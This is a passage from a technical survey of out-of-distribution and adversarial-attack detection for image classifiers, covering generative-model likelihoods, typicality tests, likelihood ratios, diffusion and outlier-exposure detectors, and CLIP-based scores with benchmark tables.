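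They reported negative log-likelihood in bits per pixel value, so a lower figure means a more probable image. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits, and images of house numbers averaged 2.389. The difference of 1.075 bits comes to about 3,300 bits for a whole image, so by these averages the model gave a house number a density about $2^{3300}$ times higher than that of a CIFAR-10 photograph, the kind of image it was trained on. A detector that flagged improbable images would therefore flag the CIFAR-10 photographs before the house numbers.

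The same thing happened with a PixelCNN and a VAE, and with models trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes, gave higher likelihoods to MNIST digits than to clothes. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. The effect was not symmetric, however, since a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

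Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to the spread of the pixel values. If two datasets have the same mean, the difference in their average log-likelihoods is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac12 \operatorname{Tr}\big\{H\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\},$$

where $p^*$ is the training distribution, $q$ the other one, $\Sigma$ the covariance of each, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $\log p$ at the mean. For a simplified version of Glow, they showed that the curvature is negative, so the dataset with less variance gets the higher likelihood. House numbers have roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 images and 11% to 21% less variance, depending on the colour channel. Making images greyer, which also reduces variance, raised their likelihood too, and images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood of all.

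A PixelCNN's likelihood depends heavily on how predictable each pixel is from its neighbours. An attack's noise makes pixels less predictable, so it can lower the likelihood even when it is almost invisible. The same model can still assign a higher likelihood to a house number than to a photograph, because the smooth surfaces around the number make pixels easier to predict.

### Typicality

The training images needn't be the most probable ones. A standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but the number of possible points at distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^{d-1}$. The probability of drawing a point at that distance is therefore proportional to

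$$r^{d-1} e^{-r^2/2},$$

which peaks at $r = \sqrt{d-1}$. With $d = 3072$, nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about 55 units from the centre. The centre has a density $e^{1536}$ times that of a point in the shell, but a sample almost never lands near it. If the centre is a plain grey image, the model considers grey the most probable image and in practice never generates it.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, conjectured that deep generative models behave in the same way. The CIFAR-10 model never generated anything that looked like a house number, although it gave house numbers higher likelihoods. They proposed flagging images whose likelihood is unusual in either direction:

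$$a_{\text{typ}}(x) = \big|-\log p(x) - \hat H\big|$$

Here $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training images. The threshold comes from normal images held back from training. For a batch, the test uses the batch average of $-\log p$.

In the Gaussian example, the test flags nearly all images with the same mean and 20% less variance. Their average squared distance from the centre is 2,458 instead of 3,072, and since the standard deviation is only 78, they lie well inside the shell.

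Real images are harder for the typicality test. Nalisnick and colleagues reported success in several of the cases where the plain likelihood had failed, but the results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between models. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) compared generative detectors on 12 pairs of datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the typicality test had an AUROC of 71.4% on house numbers and 46.9% on celebrity faces, slightly below chance. One likely reason for these weak results is that ordinary photographs vary greatly in how predictable their pixels are, so their likelihoods spread much more widely than those in the Gaussian example. The test also can't detect abnormal images whose likelihoods match those of normal ones. According to *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), it is also difficult to define a typical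 set with the same guarantees for more complicated distributions.

### Correcting the likelihood

Other researchers kept the likelihood and tried to subtract the part that has nothing to do with the content of the image. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, came to the problem from bacterial DNA, where the likelihood of a sequence depended heavily on how many of its letters were G or C. In images, the counterpart is the background. They trained a second model, $p_0$, on copies of the training images with random pixels replaced, usually 10% to 20% of them. This destroys most of the objects but preserves the general statistics. The score, which is higher for more normal images, is

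$$s_{\text{LLR}}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p_0(x).$$

Suppose a photograph takes 10,000 bits under the main model and 10,600 under the background model, while a house number takes 7,000 and 7,100. The house number is more probable under both models. But the main model saves 600 bits on the photograph and only 100 on the house number, so the photograph has the higher likelihood ratio and is ranked as more normal. With Fashion-MNIST as the normal data and MNIST as the abnormal data, using the ratio raised the AUROC of a PixelCNN from 9.1% to 99.6%.

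The method needs a good background model. Ren and colleagues chose its settings with a separate OOD dataset, although simulated OOD data can also be used. *Resultant* (2024) points out that improvement isn't guaranteed. Subtracting $\log p_0$ increases the average gap between normal and OOD images only if the background model gives the OOD images a higher average log-likelihood than the normal ones. The subtraction may make detection worse when the OOD images are more complicated than the training data.

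*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) replaces the background model with an ordinary image compressor. If $L(x)$ is the size of the compressed file in bits, the abnormality score is

$$a_{\text{IC}}(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x).$$

A simple image has a high likelihood and a small file, so the two effects partly cancel. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) explains that this method is also a likelihood ratio, in which the second distribution is proportional to $2^{-L(x)}$, where $L(x)$ is the file size in bits. The method needs no additional training.

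The correction doesn't necessarily work on newer models. When Javid and colleagues tested it on diffusion models, the average AUROC was 57.6%, compared with 58.4% for the uncorrected likelihood. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that an image's complexity mainly affects the parts of the likelihood bound computed at low noise levels. The paper's complexity-corrected ratio for diffusion models performed about as well as the best generative detectors of the time.

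Likelihood regret, which Xiao, Yan and Amit proposed in 2020, applies to variational autoencoders. It keeps the decoder fixed and searches for the distribution over codes that suits one particular image best. If $\mathcal{L}(x;q)$ is the lower bound on the log-likelihood, the score is the improvement over the trained encoder's answer:

$$a_{\text{LR}}(x) = \max_{q}\,\mathcal{L}(x; q) - \mathcal{L}\big(x; q(z\mid x)\big)$$

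For a normal image, the encoder's output should already be close to the best answer, so optimising it further gains little. An unfamiliar image leaves more room for improvement, even if its likelihood is high. Xiao and colleagues reported that the regret could separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 images where the plain likelihood failed. The method requires a separate optimisation for every image.

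### Diffusion models

Since 2023, many detectors have gone back to reconstruction, using diffusion models. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. The detector mixes the image with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, lets the network $D$ restore it, and measures the difference:

$$a_{\text{diff}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|D(\alpha_t x + \beta_t \epsilon,\, t) - x\big\|^2$$

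The numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ set the proportions of image and noise. DDPM-OOD, a detector from 2023, averages the reconstruction error over several noise levels. LMD, from the same year, removes parts of the image and uses the diffusion model to fill them in.

Javid and colleagues show that this error can also be higher for normal images than for abnormal ones. Suppose that each image is a single pixel, with a value of $-1$ or $+1$, equally often, if it is normal and 0 if it is abnormal. Under heavy noise, the network can't distinguish the two normal values, so it minimizes its expected error by outputting a value close to 0. It therefore restores the abnormal image almost perfectly and both kinds of normal image badly. With little noise, the abnormal image has the higher error, because the network restores $-1$ and $+1$ correctly and pushes 0 towards one of them. In general, the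 average error on abnormal images minus that on normal ones has two parts. The first measures how badly the model fits the abnormal images and can't be negative. The second is the difference in how hard the images are to restore, which is negative if the abnormal ones are easier.

DUO, their detector, adds a measure of sensitivity. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions and records how strongly the network's inner features respond. In the one-pixel example, a small nudge near 0 changes which normal value seems more likely, so the response there is strong even when the reconstruction error is low. DUO standardises both measures on normal images, combines them in a weighted sum, and needs no OOD images for tuning.

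The figures below come from Javid and colleagues' own comparison. The first two columns show AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, and the third shows the average over all 12 dataset pairs. Times are for one image at a time on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. DiffPath follows the path by which the model turns an image into noise, and EigenScore estimates how much the possible clean versions of a noisy image vary.

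| Detector | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Average | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality test | 71.4% | 55.8% | 70.1% | not given |
| LMD | 82.1% | 60.1% | 77.1% | 190.85 |
| DiffPath | 72.9% | 55.4% | 78.4% | 0.29 |
| DDPM-OOD | 94.4% | 61.8% | 81.7% | 3.62 |
| EigenScore | 81.0% | 88.0% | 83.8% | 9.48 |
| DUO | 98.6% | 87.6% | 89.7% | 0.28 |

The averages hide large differences. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, DUO's AUROC was only 65.7% on CIFAR-10. On celebrity faces it was 54.4%, compared with 88.7% for DiffPath. DUO ran the network 197 times per image, compared with 10,000 times for LMD, but it still needs a diffusion model trained on the normal images. That can mean considerable extra training for an operator who otherwise only needs a classifier.

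Researchers mostly use diffusion models against attacks by cleaning the image before classification, as PixelDefend did with PixelCNN. They add noise to the image, which masks the attacker's small change, and the diffusion model then removes both. An operator can also detect attacks by comparing the classifier's predictions before and after cleaning, as MagNet does with its autoencoder. The noise must be strong enough to mask the attack without erasing details that the classifier needs. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) describes purifiers that typically use only 10% to 15% of the full noising process.

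Even so, restoration can turn a correct answer into a wrong one when an image differs slightly from the training data, and the classifier's accuracy on ordinary clean images doesn't reveal the problem. A detector that compares predictions would probably flag a harmless change of camera or weather as well as an attack.

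## Detectors trained on examples of abnormal images

Most of the detectors described so far learn what normal images look like and flag whatever differs. A detector can also learn from examples of what it should catch, such as attacked copies of the training photographs or pictures from other datasets. Some of the reviews that Aldahdooh and colleagues describe call an attack detector supervised if its training included adversarial examples, and unsupervised if it used only normal images. The LID and Mahalanobis detectors are partly supervised, because they use attacked images to set each layer's weight. The supervised detectors below learn nearly everything from their examples, so their results depend heavily on which examples their builders chose.

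### Learning to recognise attacks

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small network to an inner layer of a classifier. The small network reads that layer's features and outputs a probability $p_{\text{adv}}$ that somebody has attacked the image. The training had three steps:

1. They trained the classifier on normal images as usual and froze its weights.
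2. They attacked every training image with one chosen method, which gave them equal numbers of normal and attacked images.
3. They trained the small network to tell the two apart. For each image $x$ and its attacked copy $x'$, it minimises

$$-\log\big(1-p_{\text{adv}}(x)\big) - \log p_{\text{adv}}(x').$$

On CIFAR-10, the training set consisted of 45,000 photographs and their attacked copies. The attacks were FGSM, BIM and DeepFool, the last two in both an $L_\infty$ and an $L_2$ version. FGSM and the $L_\infty$ version of BIM changed no pixel value by more than 4 of the 255 brightness steps, which people can't see. When the test attack was the same as the training attack, the detector's accuracy was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 10%. Half of the test images were normal, so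 guessing would give 50%. The attacked half included images that the classifier still got right, so these figures measure how well the detector recognises altered images, which can differ from how many successful attacks it stops.

Metzen and colleagues suggest that the detector learns the directions in which attacks move images. An attack moves an image away from normal images and towards a nearby class boundary, and a network that has seen many such changes may recognise new ones. This works only if the attack chooses its changes consistently, because irregular choices among many possible changes would be harder to learn.

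In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) trained a separate binary classifier to distinguish clean images from adversarial ones and reported over 99% accuracy. They also investigated how poorly such defences generalise, a limitation they attributed to all defences at the time.

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) added an extra class to the classifier's $K$ ordinary classes and trained the network to put adversarial examples there. The training attacks included FGSM and a method that changes the most influential inputs. Images assigned to the extra class are flagged, so an attacker has to make the classifier choose a wrong ordinary class.

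They tested the extra class on MNIST and on two non-image datasets, one of Android apps and one of medical data. On two of the three datasets, the network put more than 80% of the adversarial examples in the extra class. On the third it seldom caught them, but attackers had to make changes 150% larger. When the network missed an attack because the change was small, it often still gave the correct answer. Attacks computed on a substitute model were easier to catch than those computed on the network itself. They concede in a footnote that attacks based on optimisation get past the method, though these attacks take more computation.

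Grosse and colleagues, who also tested whole batches of inputs statistically, argued that detection should work in general because adversarial examples come from a different distribution than the one the network learned. Otherwise, they reasoned, the network would classify them correctly. This isn't quite right, since networks also misclassify some ordinary test images. And even if every attack produces images from a different distribution, each attack may differ in its own way, so a detector trained to recognise one attack may not recognise another.

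### From one attack to another

Metzen and colleagues tested this by training a detector on each of their five attacks and then running it on all five. They used ten ImageNet classes, with 10,000 training images and 500 test images, and VGG16, an older standard network, as the classifier. The table shows the detector's accuracy:

| Trained on | FGSM | BIM ($L_\infty$) | BIM ($L_2$) | DeepFool ($L_2$) | DeepFool ($L_\infty$) |
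|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89% | 84% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
| BIM ($L_\infty$) | 88% | 87% | 74% | 66% | 83% |
| BIM ($L_2$) | 63% | 61% | 90% | 78% | 69% |
| DeepFool ($L_2$) | 84% | 81% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| DeepFool ($L_\infty$) | 89% | 89% | 87% | 81% | 91% |

When a detector faces a new attack, the share of attacked images it catches falls by twice as much as its accuracy, because half the test set is normal images, on which it raises the same false alarms whatever the attack. The detector trained on FGSM was 89% accurate on FGSM but 61% accurate on the $L_2$ version of DeepFool, so the share of attacked images it caught must have fallen by about 56 percentage points, to at most 44%.

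Transfer also depended on direction. A detector trained on the $L_2$ version of DeepFool had an accuracy of 84% on FGSM, while one trained on FGSM had an accuracy of 61% on that version of DeepFool. Metzen and colleagues conclude that detectors transfer best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. As this would suggest, training on DeepFool, the strongest attack in their tests, worked well on the ImageNet photographs. On CIFAR-10, however, detectors trained on DeepFool transferred poorly to other attacks, while those trained on BIM did fairly well on DeepFool, which an operator could hardly have predicted without running the tests.

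When the attack was the same, detectors usually recognised changes larger than those they were trained on, but often missed smaller ones. Training on small changes can also fail. On the ImageNet photographs, with an $L_2$ budget of 400 (about one brightness step per pixel value on average), the detector trained on BIM did no better than guessing. A detector trained on changes three times as large reached 78% on the same images, so the small changes were detectable, but the first detector had not learned to detect them.

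These results support the main argument against supervised detectors, that they cover only the kinds of abnormal images in their training examples. The builder has to guess which attacks will be used, and an attacker can choose a different one. One remedy is to train on many attacks at once, which Metzen and colleagues call essential future work, but the training can include only attacks that already exist. Learning less from the examples may also help a detector catch attacks it wasn't trained on. The Mahalanobis detector, which learns little more than its layer weights from attacked images, detected most attacks well after training on FGSM alone.

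### A filter from image forensics

People who look for secret messages hidden in pictures face a similar problem to attack detectors, because hiding a message also means changing many pixels slightly. Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, borrowed one of the earliest tools of that field, which is called steganalysis. The tool predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours:

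$$\hat x = \tfrac12\,(\text{sum of the four side neighbours}) - \tfrac14\,(\text{sum of the four corner neighbours})$$

On a plain surface or an even gradient, the prediction is exact. Changing a pixel on its own makes it differ from its predicted value. The detector averages these differences over the image, giving more weight to pixels in smooth areas, and flags the image if the average is too high.

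Unlike the other detectors here, the filter needs no examples of attacks. Schöttle and colleagues set the threshold at the highest value among 50,000 clean MNIST digits, and it raised no false alarms in their tests. They then attacked two networks with projected gradient descent, one with ordinary training and one whose training had included attacked images to make it more robust. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the table shows the share of attacked images that the filter caught:

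| Largest change to a pixel | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 98.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 84.8% |

The attack method was the same in both columns, but changing the target to the robust network reduced detection at a budget of 0.3 from 100% to 4.7%. Attacks on that network changed more pixels and changed them more evenly. If a pixel and all its neighbours become brighter by the same amount, its predicted value rises with its actual value and the filter detects nothing. A detector can therefore depend on particular attacks without being trained on any, if its formula relies on changes being uneven.

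The two defences complemented each other. At every budget, in at least 96% of cases, either the filter caught the attack or the robust network classified the digit correctly. But the pixels of a digit on a black background are unusually easy to predict from their neighbours. Pixels in photographs of fur or grass are much harder to predict. Attacks on photographs also usually use a budget of 0.05 or less, and the filter caught nothing at 0.05.

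### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich brought supervised training to distribution shift in 2019, with a method called outlier exposure. It trains the classifier on two sets of images at once. The first is the usual labelled set. The second, the auxiliary set, contains images $x'$ that belong to none of the classes, and the network learns to spread its probability evenly over them:

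$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second. The second term is smallest when every class gets a probability of $1/K$. With four classes, it is 3.46 for an auxiliary image with probabilities of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), compared with 1.39 for an even spread. Its derivative with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $p_k - 1/K$, so it pushes down the logits of classes with probabilities above $1/K$ and pushes up those of classes below it. After training, a detector can use any score computed from the output, such as the maximum softmax probability.

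The coverage argument applies here too, because nobody can collect examples of every kind of abnormal image. Hendrycks and his co-authors replied that the auxiliary images needn't match those the detector will receive in use. If the collection is large and varied, they argued, the network should learn to give low-confidence predictions on outliers in general, including new kinds.

Evidence from small benchmarks supports these detectors. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 300,000 random images as the auxiliary set. The test images came from six other datasets, including house numbers, textures and scenes. Outlier exposure raised the average AUROC of the softmax score from 93.4% to 98.6%. The maximum logit and the energy score also reached 98.6%, so the choice among these three scores hardly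 mattered. Adding ReAct's clipping to the energy score, however, lowered its AUROC to 84.5%. Outlier exposure also reduced the classifier's accuracy from 95.5% to 94.2%.

The gain was less reliable when the abnormal images were new classes from the same dataset. For a network trained on some of the classes in TinyImageNet and tested on the others, outlier exposure lowered the AUROC of the softmax score from 79.8% to 78.7%.

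### Outlier exposure on larger benchmarks

Wang and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a larger network, ResNet-50, and larger datasets. They tried two auxiliary sets, photographs of places and YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million photographs from the website Flickr. The score was the maximum logit, and the figures are AUROC:

| Abnormal images | No auxiliary set | Places | YFCC15M |
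|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs with noise, blur or weather | 67.9% | 61.8% | 64.1% |
| Artistic renditions of ImageNet classes | 86.7% | 80.5% | 82.0% |
| New classes, easy | 80.3% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| New classes, hard | 75.1% | 75.6% | 72.6% |
| New bird species, easy | 88.3% | 79.2% | 75.2% |
| New bird species, hard | 79.3% | 73.8% | 70.3% |

Outlier exposure with YFCC15M made detection worse in every row of the table. With photographs of places, it helped only on the new ImageNet classes, by at most two points. Both auxiliary sets also lowered the AUROC in all four of the paper's tests on new models of cars and aircraft.

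To find out why, Wang and colleagues looked for the test images' nearest neighbours among the normal training images and the auxiliary ones. On the small benchmarks, the nearest neighbours were auxiliary images, so the network had already learned during training to treat similar pictures as outliers. This was not consistently true on the large benchmarks. The researchers also found that detection got worse as the distance in feature space between the auxiliary and test images grew.

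The reply to the coverage argument therefore holds only in part. Auxiliary images can help a detector with other datasets, but they have to resemble the test images, and a large auxiliary set doesn't ensure that. A network probably learns little from random photographs about how to tell a known species of sparrow from an unknown one. Later methods select or alter the auxiliary images to make them more useful, and some train on the outliers they can construct that are hardest to detect.

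### Synthetic outliers

If the useful outliers are those close to the training images, a network could generate its own. VOS (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) does this in feature space. It fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, draws random points from each Gaussian, and keeps the least probable ones as outliers. The network then learns to separate these points from the features of real images by their energy. VOS needs no abnormal images for training, but its outliers are feature vectors rather than images, so the early layers learn nothing from them.

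Other methods generate outlier images. Dream-OOD, for example, uses a diffusion model, which brings in knowledge from outside the training set. Regmi, in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, a 2026 conference paper, makes outliers from the classifier's own training photographs. The method, ASCOOD, computes how the logit of the correct class $y$ depends on each pixel and adds a large multiple of the result to the image:

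$$x' = x + \alpha\,G, \qquad G = \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial x}$$

The values of $G$ are largest at the pixels the network relies on most to classify the image. In a photograph of a bird on a lake, the step corrupts the bird and leaves most of the lake intact, and setting the small values of $G$ to zero preserves more of the background. The loss has the same two parts as in outlier exposure, so it trains the network to classify the original and to make a low-confidence prediction on the corrupted copy.

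Adding $G$ also raises the logit of the correct class, just as ODIN's small change raises the network's confidence. The outlier no longer shows a proper bird, but the network tends to classify it as one, so training can correct that error. Subtracting $G$ would also ruin the bird, but the network would already be less confident about the result. In a test on new car models, the AUROC was 91.9% with addition, 86.3% with subtraction and 85.4% with shuffling of the important pixels.

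Regmi compared ASCOOD with more than 30 other methods. Each column below is for one normal dataset, and the figures are AUROC. For the aircraft and car datasets, the abnormal images show aircraft or car models absent from training. In Waterbirds, the background usually indicates the kind of bird, and the abnormal images have similar backgrounds but none of the birds.

| Method | Aircraft | Cars | Waterbirds | Celebrity faces | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
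|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 80.5% | 87.1% | 77.2% | 82.5% | 78.5% | 91.1% |
| Energy | 85.8% | 86.8% | 77.7% | 82.5% | 80.8% | 91.6% |
| VOS | 85.4% | 86.4% | 78.7% | 82.6% | 81.4% | 92.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 82.9% | 85.6% | 92.6% | 70.2% | 86.8% | 92.8% |
| ASCOOD | 89.8% | 91.9% | 97.5% | 86.5% | 91.4% | 98.3% |

VOS stayed within a point of the plain energy score, so its outliers added little in these tests. Outlier exposure was again inconsistent. With photographs of cars as the auxiliary set, its AUROC was 15 points higher than the softmax score's on Waterbirds but 12 points lower on celebrity faces. ASCOOD did best in all six columns, with almost no loss of classification accuracy. Its largest gain over the softmax score was on Waterbirds, where its outliers look most like the test images because both keep the background and lack a recognisable bird.

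ASCOOD also rescales all feature vectors to the same length, which is meant to curb overconfidence. This accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Without the rescaling, the AUROC was still 90.2% on cars and 88.7% on aircraft.

With 100 ImageNet classes as the normal data, ASCOOD's average AUROC over three sets of abnormal images was 94.0%, compared with 90.4% for Dream-OOD and 88.7% for VOS. Its lead over Dream-OOD was smaller on the near-OOD set SSB-hard, at 83.9% to 83.3%. Regmi's main comparisons don't include fog, noise or attacks. ASCOOD uses its outliers to train the network to be unsure when the object is gone, but in foggy, noisy or attacked images the object is still there.

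## Detectors that use a separate pretrained vision model

Outlier exposure works best when the auxiliary images resemble the abnormal ones, but builders can rarely arrange this. A foundation model, a large model pretrained on hundreds of millions of varied images, is more likely to have been trained on similar images. Several recent detectors use a foundation model's features to detect abnormal images, and need no access to the internals of the classifier they protect.

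### Matching an image to class names

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of one network for images and one for text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images so that an image and its caption get similar feature vectors. CLIP can therefore classify images without further training. It compares the image's vector with the vector of a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class with the highest cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

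CLIP picks a class even if none fits. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned the similarities $s_i$ into a score called maximum concept matching (MCM), which is higher for more normal images:

$$s_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

This is the maximum softmax probability with similarities in place of logits. CLIP's similarities are typically about 0.3 for a matching caption and 0.1 for a non-matching one. With $\tau = 1$, the value Ming and colleagues mostly used, the score therefore in effect measures how far the top similarity is above the average, as ODIN does with logits at a high temperature. Suppose two images have a top similarity of 0.28 among 100 classes, but the other 99 similarities are all 0.15 for the first image and 0.22 for the second. The top similarity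 can't separate the images, but their MCM scores differ, at 0.0114 and 0.0106.

With ImageNet-1K as the normal data, the softmax lowered the average FPR95 from 69.1% to 42.7% over the usual test sets of species, scenes and textures. A larger CLIP model reached 38.2%. With 196 car models as the normal classes, FPR95 was 0.08%, but the same test sets were easier to separate because they contain little that looks like a car. A harder test used ten ImageNet classes as normal and twenty similar classes (as with dogs and wolves) as abnormal, and FPR95 was 5.0%.

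Labelled training images still improved detection. When Ming and colleagues used them to train a new last layer on the larger CLIP's image features, the energy score had an FPR95 of 29.4% on ImageNet-1K, nearly nine points lower than MCM's. CLIP was also the classifier in the MCM tests, but an operator can run MCM alongside any classifier because it requires only the class names.

### Names of unrelated classes

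MCM compares an image only with the known classes. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, added thousands of other words, which they call negative labels. Their detector, NegLabel, works in three steps:

1. It takes the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a lexical database of English, and uses CLIP's text network to measure how far each word is from the class names.
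2. It keeps the 10,000 words that are farthest away. To stop one odd class name from deciding the matter, it measures a word's distance at the 5th percentile of its distances to all classes instead of the minimum.
3. It compares the image with the class names and the negative labels, and computes the share of the total that goes to the classes.

If $s_i$ are the similarities to the $K$ class names and $\tilde s_j$ those to the $M$ negative labels, the score is

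$$s_{\text{neg}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\tilde s_j/\tau}}.$$

The temperature is 0.01, so small differences in similarity change the score a lot. If one class name and one negative label dominate, similarities of 0.28 to the class name and 0.24 to the negative label give a score of 98%, while 0.24 and 0.27 give 5%. The detector splits the negative labels into 100 groups and averages the scores, which reduces the error when a negative label happens to match a normal image.

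Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of many labels with a simple model. Suppose each negative label independently matches a normal image with probability 1% and an OOD image with probability 1.5%. With 100 labels, the expected numbers of matches are 1 and 1.5, and the difference is smaller than the chance variation. With 10,000 labels, they are 100 and 150, with standard deviations of about 10 and 12. Real words overlap in meaning, so adding labels eventually stops helping. AUROC on ImageNet-1K peaked at 94.2% with 10,000 labels and fell to 92.7% with 50,000.

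The choice of words matters too. The 100 words farthest from the class names gave an AUROC of 53%, close to guessing, because they were far from the OOD images as well. A random 100 gave 90%. The table shows FPR95 with ImageNet-1K as the normal data, all from Jiang and colleagues' comparison using the same size of CLIP:

| Score | Species | Scenes (SUN) | Scenes (Places) | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
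| Energy, CLIP trained further on ImageNet | 26.1% | 36.0% | 39.9% | 57.6% | 39.9% |
| MCM | 32.2% | 38.8% | 46.2% | 58.5% | 43.9% |
| NegLabel, words from WordNet | 1.9% | 20.5% | 35.6% | 43.6% | 25.4% |
| NegLabel, English Wikipedia titles | 20.9% | 36.1% | 47.5% | 86.7% | 47.8% |

With Wikipedia titles as negative labels, the method did worse on average than MCM, which uses no negative labels, although Jiang and colleagues describe the method as robust to the source of the words. The loss came mainly from textures, possibly because WordNet supplies adjectives, while encyclopedia titles rarely describe a surface. *NegAS* (2026), which looks for unknown objects within an image, uses a language model to propose the negative labels.

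NegLabel adds up an image's similarities to all the classes, so an image that could be either of two dog breeds still scores high. Jiang and colleagues count this as an advantage when the appearance of images changes. They treated several altered versions of ImageNet as normal data and found that NegLabel still detected new classes, while MCM got much worse. An operator who wants a warning about fog or a new camera needs a different detector, because these text-based scores contain no information about what the training images looked like.

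### Monitoring the input of a driving system

A detector can get that record by running the training images through the foundation model and modelling the density of their features. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested this on street scenes in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. They compared four foundation models: CLIP, DINO and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and Grounding DINO, which finds objects that match a text description. They used only the models' image networks, testing 19 versions in total.

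For each version they tried five ways to describe the normal features. The two simplest take the cosine similarity to the training images, either averaged over all of them or measured to their mean. The others are a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal features, a mixture of Gaussians, and a normalizing flow. The flow is the same kind of model as Glow, but it works on the foundation model's features $h$ instead of pixels. If $g$ is the function that turns them into noise, their density is

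$$p(h) = \mathcal N\big(g(h);\,0, I\big)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial g}{\partial h}\right|.$$

The determinant corrects for how much $g$ stretches or compresses the space around $h$.

The normal data were images from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Keser and colleagues used two sets with new objects, one with real obstacles on the road (Lost and Found) and one with objects that a generative model had painted into Cityscapes images. Other sets changed the conditions, with artificial fog, rain or lens flare, or with real fog, night, rain and snow. For comparison they ran seven established OOD detectors on a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel instead of one to the whole image. The table shows FPR95 for some of them:

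| Detector | Real obstacles | Painted-in objects | Artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 97% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| KNN | 78% | 91% | 88% | 94% |
| GradNorm | 43% | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Swin transformer trained on ImageNet, flow | 44% | 53% | 35% | 5% |
| CLIP (ResNet-50), flow | 52% | 57% | 53% | 16% |
| Grounding DINO (Swin transformer), flow | 16% | 2% | 0% | 2% |

Grounding DINO with a flow detected new objects far better than the older detectors did, and better than a similar network trained only on ImageNet. But for fog and rain, GradNorm did about as well without a foundation model, and CLIP's ResNet-50 did worse than GradNorm on both.

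On real weather images, Grounding DINO with a flow had an FPR95 of 2% at night, 4% in snow and 8% in fog, but 35% in rain. Real rain was harder to detect than artificial rain, which puts drops on the camera lens, while the real rain images show only a wet scene. Light artificial fog was also hard to detect, with an FPR95 of 36%.

The result depends on how well the density model suits the features. With Grounding DINO's features, similarity to the mean missed 82% of the images with painted-in objects, while the flow missed 2%. With the largest CLIP ResNet, a mixture of Gaussians did better than a flow on the real obstacles, missing 23% against the flow's 37%. Nineteen versions and five density models make 95 combinations, and Keser and colleagues featured the one that performed best in their tests. An operator who can't test on the abnormal images in advance might choose a worse one.

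### Detecting attacks with CLIP

The same idea works for attacks if the foundation model reacts to changes too small for people to see. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, found that even small attacks move an image's CLIP features, and that the movement tends to go in a consistent direction. Their detector, A4D, describes that direction in words:

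1. It uses ten fixed sentences, including "An image with noise", "An image with unnatural texture" and "An image that contains tampering".
2. It measures the cosine similarity of 200 clean images to each sentence, and records the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for sentence $j$.
3. It finds the first principal component $v$ of the standardised similarities, which is the combination of sentences that varies most among the clean images.
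4. For a new image with similarities $u_j$, it computes the abnormality score

$$a(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{10} v_j\,\frac{u_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

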